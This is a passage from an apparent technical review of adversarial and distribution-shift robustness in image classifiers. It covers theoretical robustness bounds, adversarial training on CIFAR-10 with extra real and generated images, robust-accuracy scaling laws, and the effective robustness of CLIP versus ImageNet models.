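L has a further problem for classifiers, because multiplying a network's scores by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any label. Von Berg and colleagues replaced L with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They proved that, under isoperimetry and for a finite family of classifiers, a classifier with about as many parameters as examples can't both fit noisy labels and keep this average above the order of 1/√d. For CIFAR-10, that is about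 one fiftieth of the typical length of an input, again ignoring constants. Keeping the distance large takes on the order of nd parameters, as in the original law. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances.

Bubeck and Sellke had found that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law, but left open whether two-layer networks could too. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that they can't, up to a logarithmic factor, if their activation function is made of straight pieces, as in the common ReLU network. The pieces meet at sharp creases, and creases in different places can't cancel each other out, so enormous weights can't combine to give a smooth function. For high-dimensional inputs that are far enough apart, Shmalo also constructs a smooth network that fits n examples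 with 2n neurons, so the number of parameters the law requires is close to the number actually needed in that case.

Peter relaxed isoperimetry to cover distributions in which extreme values are more common. The original bound still holds if the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Beyond that, the bound is weaker, and a smooth fit may need only on the order of n√d parameters instead of nd. For CIFAR-10, that would be about 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter also constructed a distribution for which the weaker bound is essentially tight, but only when there are hundreds of millions of parameters per example.

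If the inputs are assumed only to be bounded, the result is weaker still. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound on L of order √(n/p), without the factor d. It also proves that L must be at least of order n^(1/d) for a model of any size, because a large enough sample will contain examples that are close together but have different noisy labels. The value of n^(1/d) is 100 for ten thousand examples in two dimensions but only 1.008 for ten billion examples in 3,072 dimensions, so this crowding is no obstacle for photographs.

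None of these bounds is directly about robust error, and Bubeck and Sellke left that connection as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address it. If a smooth function memorises noisy labels, its training loss stays low even under small attacks. Its test loss under attack is still at least ν, because no predictor does better than ν on fresh data even without an attacker. Smoothness on the training set therefore doesn't protect against errors that come from memorising noise. For example, if ν is 0.25, the fit is exact, and L times the attack radius is 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.01 while the robust test loss is at least 0.25.

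### What clean data leave undecided

Even with perfect labels, an arbitrarily large model and unlimited photographs, ordinary training minimises the average loss over D. Rare inputs have little weight in that average, and inputs that D never produces have none.

Suppose D produces only two-pixel images in which the second pixel is always black, with value 0. A linear classifier with weights 1 and 0 gives each image the same score as one with weights 1 and 100, so both fit any amount of data from D equally well. But if an attacker brightens the black pixel by 0.01, the second classifier's score changes by 1, while the first one's stays the same.

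Neural networks have a version of this problem. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data that fill only some of the available directions. Each training step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the weights keep their random starting values in all the other directions. This leaves the trained network highly sensitive to changes in those other directions, and the sensitivity grows as the data fill fewer directions. More examples from the same source don't help. A penalty on large weights would help, but it changes the training objective.

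According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest achievable error, can have adversarial examples only if the data leave part of the input space empty.

Covering the space is a much stronger condition than it sounds, as Gilmer, Metz and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). Their inputs lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A boundary at radius 1.15 makes no mistakes and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. Ordinary networks learn this task almost perfectly. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) mentions one that made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet Gilmer and colleagues found misclassified points close to most correctly classified ones, even when they searched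 only on the spheres, where D produces inputs.

They proved that if a classifier gets any small fixed fraction of a sphere wrong, a change of order 1/√d can move a typical point to an error. The errors are farthest from a typical point when they all lie in one round cap. In 150,528 dimensions, a cap that covers one ten-millionth of the inner sphere is about 0.013 from a typical point. Ford and colleagues used the same arithmetic to relate errors under noise to the distance to the nearest error.

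Increasing that distance to 0.1 would require an error rate of about one in 10³²⁹. No test set could distinguish that rate from zero, and no training set would be likely to contain even one example that could correct the remaining errors. Two classifiers can both be right on every photograph anyone will ever take and still differ greatly in how easily an attacker fools them. Extra clean data can produce the more robust classifier only if something else, such as the architecture or the training procedure, already favours it.

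### How the answer depends on the distribution

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that no classifier can be robust when each class is spread over a large part of the same sphere. Nearly every point in such a class is close to the boundary between classes, whatever shape that boundary has.

The two concentric spheres are different because a robust classifier exists and finding it need not take much data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that uses the distances between points to learn the task almost perfectly from a modest number of examples, even under attack. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere. The distances from a new point to known inner points therefore show which sphere it is on. Moving the new point by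 ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the classification stays the same if ε is less than about 0.1. Standard networks fail on the same data when d is large, so a shortage of examples is not the main problem here.

Well-separated classes can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give bounds for linear classifiers. With constants left out, a robust error of 1 per cent can require 15 million examples in 150,528 dimensions if the gap between the classes is only just wide enough. If the gap has extra room equal to a twentieth of the data's diameter, 40,000 examples are enough in any number of dimensions. They also point to evidence that classes in real tasks tend to be well separated, which is encouraging only if a linear or kernel classifier can find the separation.

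Xiong and colleagues list other properties that matter, including how densely the examples of a class are packed, since attacks tend to succeed in sparse regions. They add that there is no standard way to measure the separation between classes in real datasets. They also note that these properties are hard to change one at a time. For instance, reducing the number of dimensions may also push the classes closer together. Since the number of photographs needed can't be calculated from theory, researchers have had to measure robust accuracy as the training set grows.

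## Training experiments: adversarial training on larger datasets

Researchers have done much of this measuring on a single task. The images come from CIFAR-10, and the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps on a 256-level scale, a limit written as 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so results from different years can be compared. An ordinary network on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of zero, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent.

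### Extra images without labels

People had labelled CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by hand, which makes a much larger version expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the extra examples that robustness requires don't need labels. They set the noise so that n₀ labelled examples give a standard error of at most one third. If the dimension d is large enough, adding

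ñ ≥ 288 · ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀

unlabelled examples then brings the expected robust error down to 0.1 per cent. When every example has a label, the matching bound has a 4 in place of the 288. Leaving out the labels therefore costs a constant factor, which doesn't grow with the dimension.

The method is self-training, in which a first classifier, built by averaging the labelled examples, predicts a label for each unlabelled one, and a second classifier averages those examples using the predicted labels. Each correct label adds the true pattern and each wrong one subtracts it, so if two labels in three are correct, the average contains the pattern at a third of its full strength. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so the weaker pattern does little harm if the noise also shrinks to a third. That takes about nine times as many examples as training with correct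 labels.

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues turned this into three steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to guess a label for every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together.

The third step uses a loss called TRADES, which most of the later experiments also use:

ordinary loss on x + β · [ the largest difference, over x′ in B(x), between the predictions for x and for x′ ].

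The number β sets how much weight stability gets. The second term only penalises predictions that change when the image changes slightly. It uses no labels, which is the intuition for why unlabelled images should help.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images that includes CIFAR-10 as a labelled subset. Most of the collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten categories, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise those categories plus an eleventh for everything else. They kept 50,000 high-scoring images for each of the ten, leaving out any close to test images. With these 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for the original TRADES network. Later tests with AutoAttack lowered these figures to 59.53 and 53.08 per cent.

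They also ran ordinary self-training on the same extra images, and that network reached a standard accuracy of 96.4 per cent but a robust accuracy of zero. So the extra images produced robustness only when training included adversarial attacks on them.

To test how much labels matter, Carmon and colleagues hid the labels of 531,000 extra house-number images from SVHN and trained with guessed labels instead. Adding these images raised robust accuracy from 75.3 to 86.0 per cent against perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 86.4 per cent when the true labels were used. On CIFAR-10, adding 100,000 images gave about half the gain of adding 500,000, although tuning problems make that trend uncertain.

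Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a gain could in principle mean that the attacks had become less effective. Carmon and colleagues checked this with randomised smoothing, in which a classifier votes on many noisy copies of an image. A large enough majority proves, up to a small chance of error, that no change to the image within a certain distance can alter the outcome of the vote. At a budget of 2/255, the extra images raised proven robust accuracy from 58.6 to 63.8 per cent.

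### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the real extra images with generated ones. These came from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, and this one had learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated images, and a new network then trained adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

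One million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a mid-sized network from 54.44 to 60.73 per cent. A larger network improved from 57.14 to 66.10 per cent with 100 million images and longer training. A network of the same design trained on extra real images reached 66.56 per cent in the same year.

This is odd if the problem is simply too few photographs, since the generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier was also trained on. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra images need to be varied and to fill gaps in the original set. To test this, they looked for the nearest neighbour of each new image among the training images, the test images and the other new images. Of the images made by blending pairs of training images, 90 per cent were closest to a training image and only 4 per cent to a test image. The diffusion model's images were as likely to be closest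 to a test image, which the model had not been trained on, as to a training image, at 29 per cent each.

Generated images can help without being realistic. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each category and drew a million samples, which look like coloured fog. Adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues is about how many examples a learner needs if it has no prior knowledge. A diffusion model probably supplies some prior knowledge, because its design already suits the structure of images.

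Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same procedure but changed the generator. The usual measure of a generator's quality is FID, the distance between summary statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The older model had an FID of about 3.3 and the new one 1.8, a difference invisible in the images themselves. With one million of the better images, the mid-sized network reached 63.35 per cent robust accuracy, about what Gowal and colleagues had reached with 100 million. With 50 million images, the larger network reached 70.69 per cent robust accuracy and 93.25 per cent standard accuracy.

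Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping the length of training fixed. The mid-sized network's best robust accuracy was 54.4 per cent with no generated images, 58.9 with 100,000, 62.8 with 500,000 and 64.5 with 50 million. Accuracy looks almost flat beyond 500,000, which they attribute to the size of the network. But the fixed length of training must also contribute. Training used 20 million images in all, counting repeats, and 70 per cent of them were generated, so the network was trained on at most 14 million of the 50 million.

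Much of the benefit of extra images is that they make longer training worthwhile. With 20 million images, six times as much training raised robust accuracy from 63.7 to 67.3 per cent. With only the original 50,000, robust accuracy on test images peaked early and then fell by nearly ten points, while it kept rising on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and it almost disappeared with 500,000 generated images.

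### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of seven different qualities. In these runs the networks saw almost every image only once. To the results they fitted the formula

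L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

L is a test loss that mixes performance with and without an attack, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ remains however large both become. Image quality enters through two of the terms:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16.

Lower-quality images raise the loss floor E′ and reduce B′, so collecting more of them helps less. The other fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. The linear fit accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L converts the loss into accuracy under a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack.

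Because the exponents are so small, halving the data term takes about twenty times as many images, and halving the model term takes a network about eighteen times as large. For a network with 366 million parameters, 500 million training images and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives an accuracy of about 74 per cent. Using twenty times as many images would raise that accuracy by less than three percentage points.

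According to the formula, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59 per cent robust accuracy when trained on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained their largest network on a total of 500 million images, made up of 300 million different generated images, some repeats and some original CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy was 73.71 per cent and its standard accuracy 93.68 per cent.

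With perfect images (an FID of zero) and unlimited N and D, only E = 0.48 would remain, which the straight line converts to about 90 per cent. For images from the best generator in the study, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues' record run took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ even with perfect images, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

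That estimate extends a fitted curve across nearly nine powers of ten, so it is better evidence that scaling up the same method is hopeless than of where the curve ends. A second formula that fits the same experiments has E = 0.52, which puts the ceiling at 87 per cent. Both formulas describe one family of networks, WideResNets, trained in one way. A different design could have a lower floor or larger exponents.

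### When the attack changes what the picture shows

A ceiling of 90 per cent could come from a weakness of the networks or from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues gave three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong. The three people averaged about 64 per cent correct, and each did at least 21 per cent worse than on the same images before the attack.

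If we assume that people would get the other 7,371 images right because the network did, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46 per cent. This figure nearly matches the ceiling in the formula, and it is the source of the claim that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

By a stricter count, the share of invalid images was smaller, at 7.3 per cent of the test set, or 727 images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as invalid unless at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. Some of the invalid images had become an unrecognisable blur. In 39 per cent of them, most of the participants made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of something else, for instance by giving a cat the features of a bird.

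The definition of robust error assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label. This is sometimes false for changes of up to 8/255 on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, and a classifier that saw what people see would then be marked wrong for a correct answer. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent. The attacks used during training can also alter images this way, so the network sometimes learns from mislabelled pictures, such as a dog labelled "horse".

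Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the study probably overstates human robustness, because the attack searched for changes that fooled the network, not the participants. Their 90.46 per cent is therefore not a robust accuracy like the network's 73.71 per cent. The list of invalid images is also specific to this network, because an attack on another one would produce different images. It can't permanently correct the benchmark, though it does show that 100 per cent is the wrong target.

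### The best results so far

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues still held first place on the leaderboard. The runner-up, *MeanSparse* (2024), takes their trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal signals. It scores 75.28 per cent on AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowers that to 73.10 per cent, below the original network's score.

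Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which isn't on the leaderboard. Their vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, reached 74.97 per cent robust accuracy and 95.76 per cent standard accuracy.

| Network | Extra training images | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
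|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | 95.76 | 74.97 |

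Not all of the improvement in the table comes from data. Larger networks and better tuning had already raised robust accuracy from 44 to 57 per cent without extra images. The transformer used the same 50 million images as Wang and colleagues, and a sixth as many distinct images as Bartoldson and colleagues. It trained for as long as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which helped. With a fifth of the training, it reached 72.17 per cent.

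The extra images still made a large difference. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer several times for the same number of steps, changing only the mixture of images. Under a weaker attack than AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 56.9 per cent with the original images alone and 73.8 per cent when nine in ten images were generated.

### More categories, larger photographs and captions

CIFAR-10 is an easy case because it has only ten categories. CIFAR-100 divides the same number of training images among a hundred categories. The best entry on its RobustBench leaderboard, also by Wang and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 42.7 per cent, even though it was trained with 50 million generated images. The transformer reached 44.07 per cent on CIFAR-100.

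ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and its usual perturbation budget is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models. They average 46.69 per cent robust accuracy and 73.12 per cent standard accuracy. The best model has 62.12 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.80 per cent standard accuracy. It is hard to tell from these figures whether ImageNet is easier or harder to defend than CIFAR-10, because the budget, categories and image size all differ.

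An experiment on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, comes closer to showing what new photographs add. A mid-sized network trained without extra images had a robust accuracy of 21.56 per cent. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.40 per cent by adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30 per cent by instead using a million images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The number of generated images was the same, so the larger gain must come from the generator, and most likely from the additional photographs it was trained on. Generating images from a small dataset therefore improves robustness but doesn't fully replace having more photographs.

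Adversarial training on hundreds of millions of captioned web images would take a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. It takes less computation to start with CLIP, a model already trained without attacks to match web images with their captions, and then train it adversarially on a smaller dataset. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) does this with ImageNet photographs and machine-written captions. It reports that training took about ten hours on one processor for the smaller CLIP model and six days on four processors for the larger.

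That design uses the web-scale data only for ordinary training and trains the model against attacks only on ImageNet, so it can't show whether the CIFAR-10 trend would continue if a model were trained against attacks on the whole web collection. The robustness measurements also depend on numerical precision. Attacks calculated with 32-bit numbers were significantly stronger than the same attacks with 16-bit numbers, so a model tested at the lower precision may look more robust than it is.

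### Other attacks, and accuracy on ordinary images

All of these figures apply when an attacker can change each value by at most 8 steps. Another common test on CIFAR-10 limits the overall length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares, to about 0.5. Under that limit, an attacker could change a single value by 128 steps, sixteen times what the first test allows. But changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps gives a length of 1.74, more than three times the second test's limit. Each test therefore permits changes that the other forbids, and Wang and colleagues trained separate networks for the two. *Auto-ART* (2026) runs ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models through attacks with several kinds of limit, on the grounds that a test with only one kind can miss serious failures.

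Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap falls to 14 points on CIFAR-100 and rises to 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

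Chen and colleagues proved that more data can widen this gap, but on CIFAR-10 it seems to have narrowed. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training led the earlier TRADES network by about 11 points in standard accuracy. When both methods had 500,000 extra images, the lead was about 7 points. In the theorem's terms, 8/255 behaves like a weak attack on these images, meaning that enough data eventually closes the gap. It hasn't closed yet. The transformer has the highest standard accuracy in the table, at 95.76 per cent, but the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5 per cent.

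## Comparisons across many trained models

Adversarial training experiments measure worst-case robustness, mostly on one small dataset. To study natural shifts, researchers can download models that are already trained, some on a million photographs and some on billions, and test them all on images from new sources. If more data or more varied data makes models robust, models trained on such data should lose less accuracy on the new images.

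### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to explain why this comparison needs care. The first is 80 per cent accurate on the standard test and 75 per cent accurate on shifted data, while the second scores 90 and 76 per cent. The second model is one point ahead on the shifted data, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Its lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general, so Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

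They therefore ask how accurate a typical model would be on the shifted data, given its standard accuracy. The answer is a baseline function β, which they fit to ordinary ImageNet models, meaning those with no extra data and no special training for robustness. If acc₁ is a model's standard accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted data, its effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

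They fit β after converting each accuracy x to its logit, ln[x/(1 − x)]. On this scale, an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent is about as large as one from 50 to 67 per cent, since both roughly halve the odds of a mistake. Ordinary models then lie close to a straight line.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted such a line to the accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected, using the average over five shifted test sets:

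logit β(x) = 0.76 · logit(x) − 1.49.

The five sets are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects photographed in varied scenes), ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them).

Suppose the two imaginary models earned their shifted scores on these sets. The second model's standard accuracy is 90 per cent, which has a logit of ln 9 = 2.20. The line gives a shifted logit of 0.76 × 2.20 − 1.49 = 0.18, or an accuracy of 54 per cent, so the model's effective robustness is 76 − 54 = 22 points. For the first model the line predicts 39 per cent, so its effective robustness is 36 points.

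A high ρ isn't necessarily useful. A training method can raise it by lowering standard accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little, which leaves the model worse at both. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model trained with the method and f is the same model without it. Adversarially trained networks show why both numbers matter. One of the natural tests takes a set of neighbouring video frames, which look nearly the same to a person, and counts the classifier's worst answer. These networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on it, but the ones built on ResNet-50, a common network design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

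### A survey of 204 models

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including natural shifts and synthetic changes. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

Robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to natural shifts. When the ordinary models are excluded, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to gradient attacks. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted images averaged 58 per cent accuracy on the corruptions, compared with 42 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points.

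Some results on ImageNet-R were exceptions. The same network had an effective robustness of about 10 points, and one adversarially trained network had 22.7 points, with a relative robustness of 5.7. So training on altered images can help with paintings and sculptures even if it doesn't help with ordinary photographs from a new source.

A synthetic test that predicts robustness well doesn't necessarily make good training data. One version of the brightness test had the highest correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56, but a network trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points.

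More varied training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and its effects were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. One trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5, and one trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images, had 1.1. The smallest of these collections gave the largest gain, which is hard to explain if the gain depends on the number of images. Another network trained on JFT-300M had −0.23, and one trained on the full ImageNet collection of nearly 22,000 categories had −1.35.

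The JFT-300M network with the 1.1-point gain lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the baseline. People do about equally well on the original test and ImageNetV2, so a perfectly robust classifier should lose almost nothing. On ImageNet-R, the best data-rich model had a much larger effective robustness of 29.1 points, but nobody outside the companies knew how many paintings and drawings were in its training data.

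Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images, and on subsets with fewer categories. Larger subsets gave higher accuracy on both the standard test and ImageNetV2, but effective robustness did not change. The survey therefore offers some evidence that more varied data improves effective robustness, but none that adding images from the same source does. Taori and colleagues mention that dataset size might start to matter only once standard accuracy is nearly saturated, a possibility that subsets of ImageNet can't test.

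### Why models fall on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks to check how common the straight-line pattern is. They used the probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which is very similar to the logit. Across 1,060 CIFAR-10 models, the line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the test set. For satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4 per cent.

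Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks, as did networks stopped at any point during training and networks trained on anything from 1 to 80 per cent of CIFAR-10. Training on more images from the same distribution moved a model higher up the line but kept it on the line.

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on the familiar two Gaussian clouds, with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. A shift changes the first mean to αμ + βΔ and the noise to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and β is here just a number. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ) before the shift and

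Φ[(α θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/(γσ)]

after it. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is only about 1/√d. Dropping that term leaves

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy),

a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, for instance, a model with 90 per cent standard accuracy would have about 82 per cent on the shifted data, and one with 99 per cent would have about 95. Every linear classifier lies near this line, provided its weights don't depend on Δ.

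This condition also suggests that a model could rise above the line if its training data include examples from elsewhere that contain information about Δ, because the weights can then take the shift into account. An attacker who knows θ can point Δ directly against it, making θ·Δ equal to −1 instead of about 1/√d. Two models with the same standard accuracy can then have very different accuracies under attack, so effective robustness to natural shifts does not reliably predict worst-case robustness.

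Real data include further exceptions to the linear trend. In one task, models had to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that contributed no training images. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on the new one. The line also fitted poorly for CIFAR-10 images with random noise added separately to each pixel, explaining only 44 per cent of the variation. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations between pixels as real images, the fit improved, as their theory predicted, and the line explained 93 per cent. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so its line bends at that network's accuracy. Weaker models score close to chance, while above that level each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

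Pretraining on a different dataset sometimes changed the pattern. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on satellite images were more accurate but stayed on the same line. With photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks formed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that networks learn from ImageNet to handle different camera angles, which would help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellites that always point straight down. If they are right, varied training data help when they vary in the same way that the new images differ from the old ones.

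### CLIP leaves the line

The survey of 204 models predates CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images and released in 2021. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a toucan", and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

An ordinary ResNet-101 makes about five times as many mistakes on seven natural distribution shifts as on ImageNet's own test. The CLIP models reduced the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75 per cent. By comparison, the best models trained on extra data in 2020 had gained a point or two on ImageNetV2.

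Most of this advantage disappeared when OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet. Fitting a new final layer on ImageNet's training photographs raised standard accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets. Crabbé and colleagues' accuracies for five shifted sets follow a similar pattern. The table's predictions come from their line, and all its numbers are percentages or percentage points.

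| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels only | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP training on YFCC-15M | 32 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP training on CC-12M | 36 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI's CLIP | 60 | 44 | 23 | 21 |
| The same, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76 | 43 | 35 | 8 |
| Large transformer, OpenAI's CLIP | 75 | 72 | 34 | 38 |
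| The same, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85 | 67 | 46 | 21 |

YFCC-15M and CC-12M contain about 15 and 12 million captioned web images. With the same network design, training on CC-12M gave twice the effective robustness of training on YFCC-15M, another sign that the source of the images matters as well as their number. Fine-tuning raised the large transformer's standard accuracy by 10 points but lowered its accuracy on the shifted sets by 5, so its relative robustness was −5 points.

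### How much depends on the baseline

All of these values of ρ use ImageNet as the standard test, although zero-shot CLIP never trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of standard test can reverse the result. It compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC.

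A model tends to score lower on a standard test that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts low accuracy on the shifted test, which the model can easily exceed.

Shi and colleagues instead predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each training source:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

They fitted the weights to models trained on either source or on mixtures of the two. For CLIP models trained on up to 15 million images from LAION, a public web collection, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. For larger downloaded models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, it fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though it was still 7.49 points on ImageNet-R. The two-test baseline also fitted the results far better than ImageNet accuracy alone. In the LAION comparison, it explained 98 per cent of the variation in ImageNet-R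 accuracy, compared with 22 per cent.

CLIP is highly accurate on sketches, but the choice of baseline determines whether that counts as robustness or as ordinary skill on a broader range of pictures. The original baseline is suitable for choosing between CLIP and another model with the same ImageNet accuracy, because CLIP will probably do better on unusual images. The new baseline tests whether web data make a model lose less accuracy outside its own training distribution, and they hardly do.

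The second baseline may also remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure. If a web collection contains sketches, a test drawn from it will contain them too, and a high score on that test already reflects the benefit of varied training. Shi and colleagues assume that the two standard tests are much closer to each other than to the shifted sets, and they had to label the web tests automatically from captions. Their method requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose data was never released. Crabbé and colleagues accept that the advantage disappears when both tests are used, but keep ImageNet as their reference because they study shifts away from ImageNet.

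CLIP can also rank above or below other models depending on whether researchers compare absolute or relative accuracy. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared two CLIP models with two supervised models of similar size. The supervised models were more accurate on most of the shifted and corrupted versions of ImageNet, and CLIP was more accurate only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. But the supervised models also had higher standard accuracy, at 85.5 per cent compared with about 67 per cent for the CLIP models.

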